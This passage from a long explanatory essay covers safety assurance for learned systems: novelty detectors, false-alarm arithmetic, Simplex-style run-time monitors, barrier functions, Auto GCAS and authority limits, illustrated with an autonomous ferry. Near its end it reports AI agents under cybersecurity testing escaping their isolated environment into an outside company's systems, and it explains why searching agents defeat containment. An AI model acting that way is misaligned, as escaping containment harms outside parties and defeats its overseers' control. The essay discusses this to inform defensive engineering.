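3. Sort these M scores and use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k = (1 − δ)(M + 1), rounded up, and δ is the false-alarm rate that the owner will accept.

With 99 crossings and δ = 0.05, k is 95. The chance that a new normal crossing sets off an alarm at any moment is then at most 5 per cent.

The proof assumes that the 99 recorded crossings and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new crossing's highest score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), and it exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or above. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

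The method does need exchangeability. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the guarantee holds only if there is no distribution shift between the recorded runs and the new one. If the owner records crossings in June, the low November sun may set off alarms on far more than 5 per cent of crossings. Successive images within a crossing resemble one another, so the method uses one score per crossing and treats whole crossings as exchangeable.

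The guarantee also requires a lot of data. An owner who wants at most one false alarm in 1,000 normal crossings must record at least 999 normal crossings, which takes 25 days of service. Some papers leave out the "+ 1". *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a robot failure detector with a threshold that changes during a task, does this and therefore treats its error rate as approximate. The omission matters most when there are few runs. With seven runs and a target of 15 per cent, the corrected rule uses the highest score as the threshold and allows false alarms in up to 12.5 per cent of normal runs. Without the correction, the rule uses the second-highest score, and the rate can reach 25 per cent.

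More importantly, the guarantee does not cover missed novelties. Even a detector that gave every crossing a random score would satisfy it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead uses the method to limit how often a warning system fails to warn when a person would have. The system collects states that people have marked as errors and gives a warning whenever a new state is close enough to one of them. Because it relies on recorded errors, it protects against repeats of known problems. Lowering the miss rate can also produce more false alarms.

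### Results on robots and aircraft

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared several of these scores on a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. Their detector uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next. They trained it only on normal runs and used the spread of its predictions as the score. With a conformal threshold meant to pass 85 per cent of normal runs, the detector caught 95.1 per cent of failures and passed 87.9 per cent of normal runs. An autoencoder's reconstruction error caught 45.8 per cent of failures, and random scores caught 25.7 per cent.

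The gap between the first two methods is large, but the test included only nine failures and seven normal runs. Ward and colleagues repeated it with 32 different splits of the normal runs, which shows how much the threshold depends on the runs used to set it but adds no new failures.

In one recorded failure, such a score rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable, while the robot still appeared to be gripping it firmly. The score also rose during grabs that the technician stopped without any harm. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the score returned to normal, so an alarm based on the current score would have switched off after the accident.

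In the runway study, Dario and colleagues tried three checks, separately and together. The first compared position and attitude with the limits for a normal approach. The second measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected extreme values. The third compared the network's internal features with those recorded during correct detections. The network made an error, either missing the runway or locating it poorly, on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 ordinary test images. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the errors that discarding the same number of images at random would remove.

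| Check | Errors removed (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Errors removed by random rejection (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the checks roughly halved the errors, from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of images, but mostly by discarding many images. On these images, the first two checks did little better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

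The checks ranked differently on damaged images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The check on image properties rejected every one, while the check on internal features caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. A detector that depends on the network's features can fail when the network does.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector with good test results can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the ferry's program checks its inputs once a second, and one moment in 10,000 lies outside the envelope. The detector flags 95 per cent of those moments, and 1 per cent of all the others. The chance that a flag is correct is

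0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94 per cent.

The ferry is under way for 24,000 seconds a day, so the monitor would raise about 240 false flags a day, or six per crossing, along with two correct ones. She would soon learn to ignore them all. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 moments to about one in 10,500.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is optimistic for many detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for controllers that learn by trial and error, using nine kinds of anomaly. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of anomalous moments, one detector, PEDM, had an average false-alarm rate of 37.8 per cent, ranging from 0.8 per cent for the easiest anomaly to 87.6 per cent for the hardest. At the average rate, only about one in 4,000 of the ferry's flags would be correct.

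A detector's flags are less likely to be correct when failures are rare, so a test set with far more failures than real operation makes the detector look more reliable than it would be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example from software agents that carry out airline and retail tasks. The detector catches 63.2 per cent of failures and flags 10 per cent of good runs. In the test data, 87 per cent of the runs were failures, and at least 97 per cent of the flags were correct. With the same detector, 25 per cent of flags would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6 per cent if one in 100 failed.

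One remedy is to sound the alarm only after several flags in a row. If errors in successive seconds were independent, this would work remarkably well:

| Flags in a row | Added delay | Chance that a real departure produces them at the first opportunity | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 95% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 1 second (3 metres) | 90% | 47% |
| 3 | 2 seconds (6 metres) | 86% | 98.8% |

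But errors in successive seconds are seldom independent. Glare on the water that causes a false flag will probably still be there a second later. If each false flag has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur at 0.81 per cent of normal moments instead of 0.0001 per cent, and only about 1 per cent of alarms are correct, hardly better than before.

Reducing false alarms to one moment in 10,000 would take 45 flags in a row. In the extra 44 seconds, the ferry would travel 132 metres. It needs 36 metres to stop in still water, so if the detector first flags an object at 50 metres, the alarm can come at most four seconds later. If each second's flag is independent, a real departure would also have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing 45 flags in a row. Averaging the scores avoids the need for an unbroken run, and Ward and colleagues smoothed theirs over 50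 samples, giving more weight to recent ones. Any such filter still delays the alarm and can miss a brief event.

Persistence therefore works better for fog that thickens over several minutes than for a kayak that appears from behind a moored yacht. How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the response it triggers. Six slight slowdowns per crossing might be tolerable, but six emergency stops would not be.

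### What no detector can do

Better engineering can lower these error rates, but no method can learn to detect every possible novelty. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems and gives conditions under which learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens one of those theorems. Even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap, there may be no algorithm that learns to separate them, however many familiar examples it gets.

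The training data do not determine where the familiar region ends. For example, a red sail might appear in none of the ferry's recordings. Red sails might be common in the strait and absent only by chance while the cameras were running, or they might mark a new kind of craft that behaves differently. The recordings would be identical in both cases, so the detector would have to treat the sail the same way in both, and it would be wrong in one. More recordings would settle the question for red sails, but the same problem would remain for other things the recordings lack.

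The problem becomes solvable if we assume that every novel input differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance τ. A program can then accept anything within τ of a recorded example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples are recorded. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can work out in advance how many examples they need.

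Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and common benchmarks often have such convenient properties. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorems make detection hopeless. But an owner who relies on it has to argue that the gap exists in data from her strait, under the distance measure her detector uses, because a kayak at dusk may differ from a wave by only a few dark pixels.

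### Familiar inputs, unanticipated behaviour

Even with a perfect novelty detector, a system would still make errors on familiar inputs. Dario and colleagues call these in-distribution errors and note that engineers can rarely identify their cause. One example is the ferry's detector missing the yellow buoy. Images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice can also cause such errors.

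Other failures happen after the system has recognised everything correctly, as when the ferry lurched among the dinghies or Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

Such failures limit the benefit of even a very good detector. Suppose the ferry makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 crossings, half of them on novel inputs and half on familiar ones. A detector that prevents 95 per cent of the first half and none of the second lowers the rate to

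0.001 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) = 0.000525,

or about one in 1,900 crossings. Even a detector that never missed a novelty could only halve the original rate.

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe", and point out that a system may also handle an unfamiliar situation safely. A monitor that raises an alarm in that case has correctly detected novelty, but no intervention is needed.

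### Assuring the detector

If an assurance case relies on the detector, it needs evidence that the detector works. Hodge and colleagues recommend a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of a promise that the detector will be "robust". To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector catches at least 95 per cent of novel encounters, testers would have to present it with 59 and see it catch them all (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The result applies only to novelties like those in the test. Hodge and colleagues also warn that being correct 99 per cent of the time does not guarantee safety, since the remaining 1 per cent could cause serious harm.

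The engineers must also consider what the detector shares with the system it checks. If it uses the ship detector's features, it needs little computation, but each retraining changes those features, and the old threshold no longer applies. A separate program avoids this problem but may still use the same camera. If salt covers half of the lens, neither program can find a kayak in that half. A radar contact with no matching object in the image would be better evidence that the system has missed something, if the kayak reflects enough of the signal.

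Updating the novelty detector can create a new fault. Suppose it learns from each day's images so that it stops raising alarms about harmless changes in the light. After a few weeks of kayaks at dusk, it will also class kayaks as familiar and stop raising alarms about them, though the ship detector still cannot find them. The engineers should therefore add a new kind of object to the novelty detector's data only after they have shown that the ferry can handle it.

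## Can limits on action make unanticipated behaviour safe?

Unlike a novelty detector, run-time assurance can work without recognising what is strange. It lets the ferry's learned planner issue any command, however odd, as long as a simpler controller could still keep the ferry safe afterwards. The simpler controller takes over just before it would lose that ability.

### A simple controller that guards a complex one

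Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this arrangement in 2001 in a paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His design, known as Simplex, has four parts:

1. an untrusted controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify;
2. a backup controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify;
3. a verified monitoring program, which works out where each command would lead;
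4. a switching rule, which settles when the backup takes over.

Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a simple example of two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever mistakes the fast program contains, including ones nobody anticipated.

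A ship's steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether "ten degrees to port" is correct. Sha proposes judging the state that the command would produce. The monitoring program accepts the command, even if it looks pointless, as long as the backup could still handle that state, and otherwise rejects it.

The untrusted part can also be a person. Sha's example is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. No engineer can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button.

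He also cites the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

An older approach to unreliable software was to have several teams write different versions and compare the outputs. Foo's slides on the 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise Sha's objection that splitting a budget between versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the engineers combine them. Sha thinks it is more important to have one simple, reliable part that can perform the critical functions.

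### The states from which the backup can recover

Everything depends on where the switching rule draws the line. It cannot wait until the ferry is about to hit something, because by then the backup could not stop it either. Engineers therefore define a safe set, S, of states that meet two conditions:

- no state in S is itself an accident;
- if the ferry is in S and the backup is in control, the ferry stays in S.

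The switching rule lets a command through only if the ferry will still be in S at the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

If the ferry starts in S, then at each check either the planner's command or the backup keeps it there. So the ferry is in S at every later check and never has an accident of the kind that S excludes. This holds however the planner works, even if the planner is badly trained or has just learned something new.

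This makes run-time assurance attractive for adaptive systems. An owner who updates the planner every night never completes 207 crossings with one version, but she doesn't have to prove S again after each update. The proof depends on the backup, the monitoring program and the physics of the ferry, and the update doesn't change any of them.

### Stopping before a fixed obstacle

Suppose the owner replaces the ferry with a larger, faster one. It cruises at 5 metres a second, and its backup controller can do one thing, which is to reverse the propellers and stop. The propellers take two seconds to respond and then slow the ferry by 0.1 metres a second every second. From a speed of v, it needs

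2v + v²/(2 × 0.1) metres

to stop. At 5 metres a second, that is 10 + 125 = 135 metres. The safe set consists of every combination of speed and distance in which the nearest fixed obstacle ahead is at least this far away.

The monitoring program checks once a second. When a rock is 200 metres ahead, an order to hold 5 metres a second would leave 195 metres at the next check, so the program allows it. At 139 metres, the same order would leave 134, less than the 135 the ferry needs to stop. The program rejects the order and starts the backup, and the ferry stops 4 metres short of the rock. The program would reject an order to speed up farther from the rock, since a ferry moving at 6 metres a second needs 192 metres to stop.

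The planner might be heading for the rock because it has misclassified the rock as a patch of weed, or because a timetable program has instructed it to take a short cut, and the engineers need not have anticipated either cause.

### Correcting commands gradually

Switching from full speed to full reverse is hard on passengers. With a control barrier function, the monitoring program can intervene more gently by adjusting the planner's commands before it has to take over completely.

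The engineers choose a function h of the ferry's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. They then require every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that they choose. If α is 0.05 per second, h may shrink by at most 5 per cent of its current value each second. Far from the boundary this permits large changes. At the boundary, where h is zero, it permits no decrease at all. A quantity that never loses more than a fixed share of what remains cannot fall below zero, so the ferry cannot leave the safe set.

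For the ferry, leaving out the two-second delay, h is the distance to spare after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the obstacle and b is the strongest braking available, 0.1. The distance shrinks at rate v. If the command u is the ferry's acceleration (negative when it brakes), then

dh/dt = −v − v × u/b.

Putting this into the inequality gives a limit on the command:

u ≤ b × (α × h/v − 1).

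At 5 metres a second, the limit changes as the ferry nears the rock:

| Distance to the rock | Distance to spare (h) | What the planner may order |
|---|---|---|
| 325 m | 200 m | Speed up by at most 0.1 m/s² |
| 225 m | 100 m | Hold speed or slow down |
| 175 m | 50 m | Brake at 0.05 m/s² or harder |
| 125 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 0.1 m/s² |

If the planner issues a command that the limit forbids, the monitoring program replaces it with the nearest command that the limit allows. At 175 metres, it would raise a braking command of 0.03 to 0.05 but leave a command of 0.08 unchanged.

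The inequality is useful only if, in every state in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies it. Here full braking always does, because it makes dh/dt zero. For a real ship, which also turns, drifts and responds slowly, finding a function with this property takes most of the effort.

### When the physical model is wrong

Now suppose a strong current halves the braking, so the ferry slows by only 0.05 metres a second every second. It needs

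10 + 25/(2 × 0.05) = 260 metres

to stop. The monitoring program still uses the old figure and starts the backup at about 135 metres. The ferry covers 10 metres before the propellers respond and brakes over the other 125. It reaches the rock at √(25 − 2 × 0.05 × 125), or about 3.5 metres a second, roughly 70 per cent of its original speed.

Every program has worked as designed. The barrier function fails for the same reason. In theory, full braking at the boundary keeps h at zero, but in this current h falls by 2.5 metres every second.

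The guarantee therefore holds when the planner makes an unanticipated decision, but not when the current is unanticipated. This is still useful, because the owner can look up the strongest current in the tide tables but can't look up all the ways a learned planner might go wrong. She could design for braking of 0.05 from the start. If the ferry always braked that gently as it approached the pier, each docking would take 25 seconds longer, on a crossing of about six minutes.

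But a worst-case estimate covers only the conditions somebody thought of. A rope around a propeller, for example, might halve the braking again. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for robots and vehicles, argues that systems should also check during operation whether their assumptions still hold. It suggests that when one fails, a system could, for example, operate with less autonomy, stay within a smaller area, ask a person to intervene or switch to more cautious rules.

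The ferry could test its brakes this way at every docking. Ten seconds of full braking should slow it by 1 metre per second. If it slows by only half that, the monitoring program could use the 260-metre rule until an engineer finds out why. With 40 dockings a day, these tests would soon reveal a damaged propeller, but they would miss a current that arises in the middle of the strait after the most recent docking.

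The backup also has to be able to run. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify, and each could fail on the ferry:

| Property | What it requires | How the ferry could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part | An update to the planner overwrites the stored braking figure |
| Timeliness | The simple part runs within its deadline | The planner ties up a shared processor for eight seconds, and the stopping distance grows from 135 to 175 metres |
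| Fault tolerance | The simple part works despite every fault that the engineers have listed | A power cut, which nobody listed, disables the reversing gear |

### What the monitoring program cannot see

In these examples the program had the rock's correct position. If the radar misses a wooden kayak, the program calculates a long distance to whatever lies beyond it and allows full speed. Run-time assurance removes the need to trust the planner, but the sensors still have to be reliable. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the monitoring program an easier task than the planner's. It only has to detect that something is there, without identifying it as a kayak or a buoy.

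Independence from the main system helps only while the backup is switched on. In Tempe, Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

Moving obstacles pose a different problem because they can keep approaching while the ferry stops. The ferry takes 52 seconds to stop from full speed, and in that time a dinghy coming towards it at 2 metres a second covers 104 metres. The monitoring program must therefore act when the dinghy is 239 metres away, instead of 135 for a stationary obstacle. For a speedboat doing 15 metres a second, it must act at 915 metres. Even then, the speedboat can run into the stationary ferry. Unless the engineers assume that the other helmsman will steer around the ferry, they can guarantee only that it won't be moving if it is hit.

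That assumption would be reasonable for a dinghy but not for a tanker in a narrow channel. Stopping is then no longer safe, so the safe set fails its second condition, that the backup can always keep the ferry inside it. The backup needs a second manoeuvre, such as turning out of the channel, and the monitoring program has to choose between that and stopping, which complicates the part of the system that was simple.

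The guarantee also does not cover any harm that the engineers left out of the safe set. A program like this could have kept the ferry from running down a dinghy on that calm Sunday, but the ferry would still have lurched across the channel, because h does not include lurching.

### An F-16 that pulls itself up

The best-documented system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA developed it for the F-16, and the Air Force began using it in late 2014.

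The parts of Auto GCAS closely match those of Sha's design, with the pilot in place of the untrusted controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system.

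The calculation is like the ferry's, but vertical. Suppose an F-16 in a shallow dive is losing height at 60 metres per second. About 1 g of the 5 g only holds the aircraft up, so the remaining upward acceleration is roughly 39 metres per second squared. Stopping the descent takes 60²/(2 × 39), or about 46 metres of height. If the roll takes one second, the aircraft loses another 60 metres. The system therefore has to act at 106 metres or above, and if the stored map shows a ridge 50 metres too low, the system will act too late unless its designers left a margin.

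Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, reports that by autumn 2010 test pilots had provoked 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/p rule, that supports a failure rate below about one in 550 pull-ups in situations like those tested.

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots in service, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the page is older.

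Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. Lockheed Martin describes a case in which a student pilot fainted during a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system began the recovery, and the pilot came round during it and pulled harder. He might conceivably have woken in time without help.

AFRL attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those crashes. If each crash kills about the same number of people, the system could prevent 73.5 per cent of all F-16 deaths. It does not prevent deaths from other causes, such as mid-air collisions, because it guards only against hitting the ground.

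Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked why the air force had not yet installed the system. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on its absence. He said the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

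### Why pilots accept being overruled

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that pulled up too early would interrupt their work and might spoil an attack. In the dive above, acting one second earlier would take another 60 metres of height, and the pilot could no longer fly that profile. The system therefore waits until the last instant, when a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up, so an activation almost always means that something is wrong with the pilot or his understanding of the situation.

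Researchers began studying trust in Auto GCAS before it entered service. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a project from 2012 to 2014 that sampled test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) reports that the test pilots' trust depended on the system producing few needless activations, on its pull-ups resembling their own, and on training with it.

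Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) examined the history of Auto GCAS from the engineers' side. They attributed its success to new technical solutions and to a close match between the engineers' culture and that of the test pilots. In their view, the way the teams designed and tested the system helped pilots to calibrate their trust. A development team's evidence about its own product deserves some caution, but the explanation is plausible because pilots helped to decide when the system would overrule them.

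Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots over Auto-GCAS's first year in service for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They found that the system was generally well received. They asked how the pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, about its controls and displays, and what stories they had heard about it.

The stories matter more than they would for the ferry's docking controller, which the monitor sees at work 40 times a day. By 2016 the Air Force had fitted the software to more than 600 F-16s and confirmed four saves, so hardly any pilot had experienced one. In Lee and See's terms, most pilots had little evidence of performance and had to rely on process, purpose and other people's accounts. Their trust could be well founded but still fragile, because they would also hear about a crash caused by a needless pull-up,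 and a single one could undermine it.

Interviews measure trust rather than reliance. Pilots don't need to rely on Auto GCAS in the way a ferry monitor relies on the planner, because it acts only when the pilot doesn't. Overtrust would be dangerous if pilots flew lower or pulled harder because they expected the system to save them. An attitude survey would probably not reveal this, but records of how low pilots fly before and after the system is installed might.

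Comparing Auto GCAS with MCAS, the program in the Boeing 737 MAX, shows why the choice of backup matters as much as the switching rule. Both could take control from a pilot based on sensor data. Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft away from the ground, so an unnecessary activation usually does no more than spoil a manoeuvre. MCAS pushed the nose down, so when its sensor was wrong, the override itself endangered the aircraft. An automatic override needs evidence about what happens when it acts by mistake, as well as when it fails to act. That evidence will soon have to cover more kinds of aircraft, because the US Navy plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

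### The X-62A and its safety pilots

Auto GCAS protects an aircraft from a human controller. The X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, reverses the roles. Learned software flies the aircraft, and human safety pilots are on board to stop it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has used the X-62A in a programme on AI for air combat.

In September 2023, the AI fought a mock dogfight with an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and in early 2026 it evaded a simulated missile. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, a blog post from a company that sells flights in fighter jets, reports more than 60 test flights since December 2022. In the dogfights, the two aircraft flew nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet apart and at up to 1,200 miles an hour. According to MiGFlug, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI.

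That record is encouraging but short. Sixty flights without an intervention suggest an intervention rate below about one in 20 flights, and only for the manoeuvres the testers chose. The record is also weak evidence of what the pilots thought of the AI, because a safety pilot who doubts the software may still leave the switch alone if she trusts the minimum distances and her own ability to recover.

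Her ability to recover has limits too. If 1,200 miles an hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they would cover the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Had they been on a collision course at that point, she would barely have had time to notice, let alone reach the switch and turn away. At that range, safety depends on the rules that keep the aircraft on separate paths and on any automatic limits that enforce them. The person in the cockpit can be the backup only when trouble develops more slowly.

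### Limits for every part of the system

Simplex puts one guard between the controller and the world. A different approach gives every part of a system its own limits. A part's authorised power is the range of actions it may take without approval from the part above it.

Engineers have combined this idea with 4D/RCS, a layered design for unmanned military vehicles in which each part has exactly one superior. Before acting, a part predicts the consequences of its options and ranks them. If the best option is within its authorised power, the part carries it out. If not, it refers the decision to its superior, and the chain of superiors ends with a person. A part that finds no safe option puts whatever it controls into a fail-safe mode and informs the other parts.

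On the ferry, the limits might look like this:

| Part | May do alone | Refers upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Engine controller | Change thrust by up to 20 per cent a second | Larger changes, to the planner |
| Planner | Turn by up to 15 degrees and choose any speed up to 5 m/s | Sharper turns, to the supervising program |
| Supervising program | Choose between approved routes, or hold position | Leaving the approved routes, to the monitor |

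The main purpose of these limits is legal. After an accident, an investigator should be able to trace every action to a person or organisation that authorised it, even if a learned component made the decision. The limits also let a component behave unpredictably within its range. For example, the planner can use a newly learned approach to the pier if it needs only gentle turns, but somebody else has to agree if it needs a 40-degree swing.

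Limits on single actions can still permit a harmful sequence. Six turns of 15 degrees, each of which the planner is authorised to make, point the ferry at right angles to its course. The planner and the timetable program that made the ferry lurch among the dinghies would both have stayed within any sensible limits. An action may also be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Full speed is fine in mid-strait but not 20 metres from the pier, where the ferry could stop in time with normal braking only if it were travelling at about 1.8 metres a second or less. Engineers therefore have to make the limits depend on the ferry's state, which leads back to safe sets and barrier functions.

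Referring decisions to the monitor also takes up her time. Suppose the ferry has 12 parts, and each sends her one decision in every 20 crossings. She receives about 24 requests a day. If nearly all of them are sound, she will have approved about 1,000 after six weeks and may have started approving them without looking, like the operators who stop checking automation that seldom fails. Wider ranges would reduce the number of requests but let more unexamined actions through.

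### Redrawing the limits during a voyage

The limits described so far rest on figures that engineers set in advance. A method called SAVE recalculates them while a ship is under way. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simplified model of an autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessel.

SAVE divides the ship's surroundings into situations. In the introductory example, each situation combines the number of vessels of each type (none, low or high) with the time to a possible collision (short or long), giving 18 situations. A table gives the probability of passing from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. A model-checking program uses this table to calculate the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations.

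During a voyage, new observations change the probabilities. If the calculated chance of failure rises above a set bound, SAVE finds the situation that exceeds the bound by the most and blocks the ship from continuing from it. In the ship model, this means making an emergency stop there. SAVE then recalculates and, if the chance of failure is still above the bound, blocks another situation, up to four in total.

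Vázquez and colleagues created 20 variants by randomly changing the probabilities to represent events such as vessels moving faster than expected. The changes broke at least one requirement in every variant, so a fixed controller was bound to fail in all 20. SAVE brought the ship back within its requirements in 14 of them.

The requirements were very lenient, however. One was that the chance of a near-collision within 50 situations should be below 0.95. If that chance were the same in every situation, p would satisfy

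1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.95,

which gives p ≈ 0.058, or one near-collision in every 17 situations. On the ferry, with five encounters per crossing, a controller just inside this bound would have nearly 12 near-collisions a day. The other requirement, on having enough time to react, allowed a failure probability of just under 0.99.

SAVE scores a violation by how far the probability exceeds the bound, so the highest possible score for near-collisions is 0.05. Several of the disturbed variants scored 0.04999, so a near-collision was practically certain. Vázquez and colleagues point out that every case SAVE failed to repair scored above 0.04. At least three cases that it repaired also scored above 0.04, so an operator cannot tell from the score alone whether the method will work.

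A stricter bound would make the results more useful, but two other assumptions would remain. When SAVE blocks a situation, it removes every path out of that situation from the model, including the paths to failure. The ship therefore counts as safe from the moment it stops, even though an emergency stop in front of a tanker may be dangerous.

The random changes also altered only the probabilities of moving between situations already on the list. A third type of vessel, or a situation the ship cannot classify, has no row in the table. SAVE can therefore respond when familiar events become unexpectedly common, such as many more close encounters than usual, but its guarantee does not cover events its designers left out. Vázquez and colleagues present the work as preliminary, but it shows that this kind of recalculation is possible during a voyage, at least with a small number of situations.

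### Limits that the system can attack

A current does not depend on the planner's goal. The limits on software agents can be different, because those limits are also software, which the agents may be able to change or bypass.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of the environment meant to isolate them and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The isolation, like the ferry's stopping rule, was a limit on action. It was meant to make the agents' behaviour harmless to outsiders without anyone having to predict it, but it relied on the false assumption that the agents had no way out.

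The safeguard that failed corresponds to Sha's first property, protection. A morphine pump's dose limit works because the patient cannot rewrite it by pressing a button. An agent with strong hacking skills is an untrusted component that is much harder to contain, because the ability being tested is finding ways past such protections. When engineers list possible faults, they tend to think of accidents, which strike weak points at random, but an agent searching for a way out can try one weak point after another.

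Suppose an isolated environment has 20 weaknesses, and its engineers independently have a 90 per cent chance of finding and closing each one. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If accidents rarely expose a remaining weakness, the environment may run for years without trouble, but an agent that looks for one may find it in an afternoon.

If 1,000 test runs end without an escape, that supports a low escape rate for those agents on those tasks. It is weak evidence about a more capable agent, which may find a route that the earlier ones could not. Engineers can strengthen the limit by making it depend less on software, for example by running the most dangerous tests on machines with no network connection. That brings the problem closer to the ferry's, where the assumptions are about cables and distances that people can measure.

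## Can the machine hand control back to its monitor in time?

Automatic limits can stop the ferry before it hits something, but they cannot always get it moving again, and some situations need a person's judgement. The monitor then has to know that something is wrong and have enough time to act.

### Signals meant to adjust trust

Designers can build a machine to signal how far its user should trust it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, call these signals algorithmic assurances. The name is confusing because "assurance" can also mean justified confidence, which a signal on a screen is not. Israelsen and Ahmed call the evidence that certifiers use "hard" assurances and the signals for users "soft" ones.

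One example is an unmanned vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while a hostile pursuer hunts for it. The vehicle might display its chance of escaping, report unexpected sensor data or explain why it turned left.

Some signals are part of how a machine works. One research vehicle learned to estimate its chance of a collision and drove more slowly when that chance rose, so people could also judge the risk from its speed. Designers could remove other signals without changing how the machine performs. Israelsen and Ahmed expect built-in signals to influence users more dependably, although designers have to plan for them from the start. A number on a screen would give the ferry's monitor only a cue, which she would miss if she wasn't looking. If the ferry slowed down whenever its detector was unsure, she would get both a cue and more time.

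Israelsen and Ahmed also advise designers to try to get users to behave correctly rather than to report the right level of trust. In one experiment they cite, feedback about a system's performance raised users' trust ratings, but their behaviour did not match those ratings.

### Learning to read a confidence display

Many AI systems report how confident they are in each answer, and these numbers are often too high. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Each of their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was correct and were immediately told whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI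 was correct half the time, and someone who interpreted its confidence perfectly would have scored 97 per cent.

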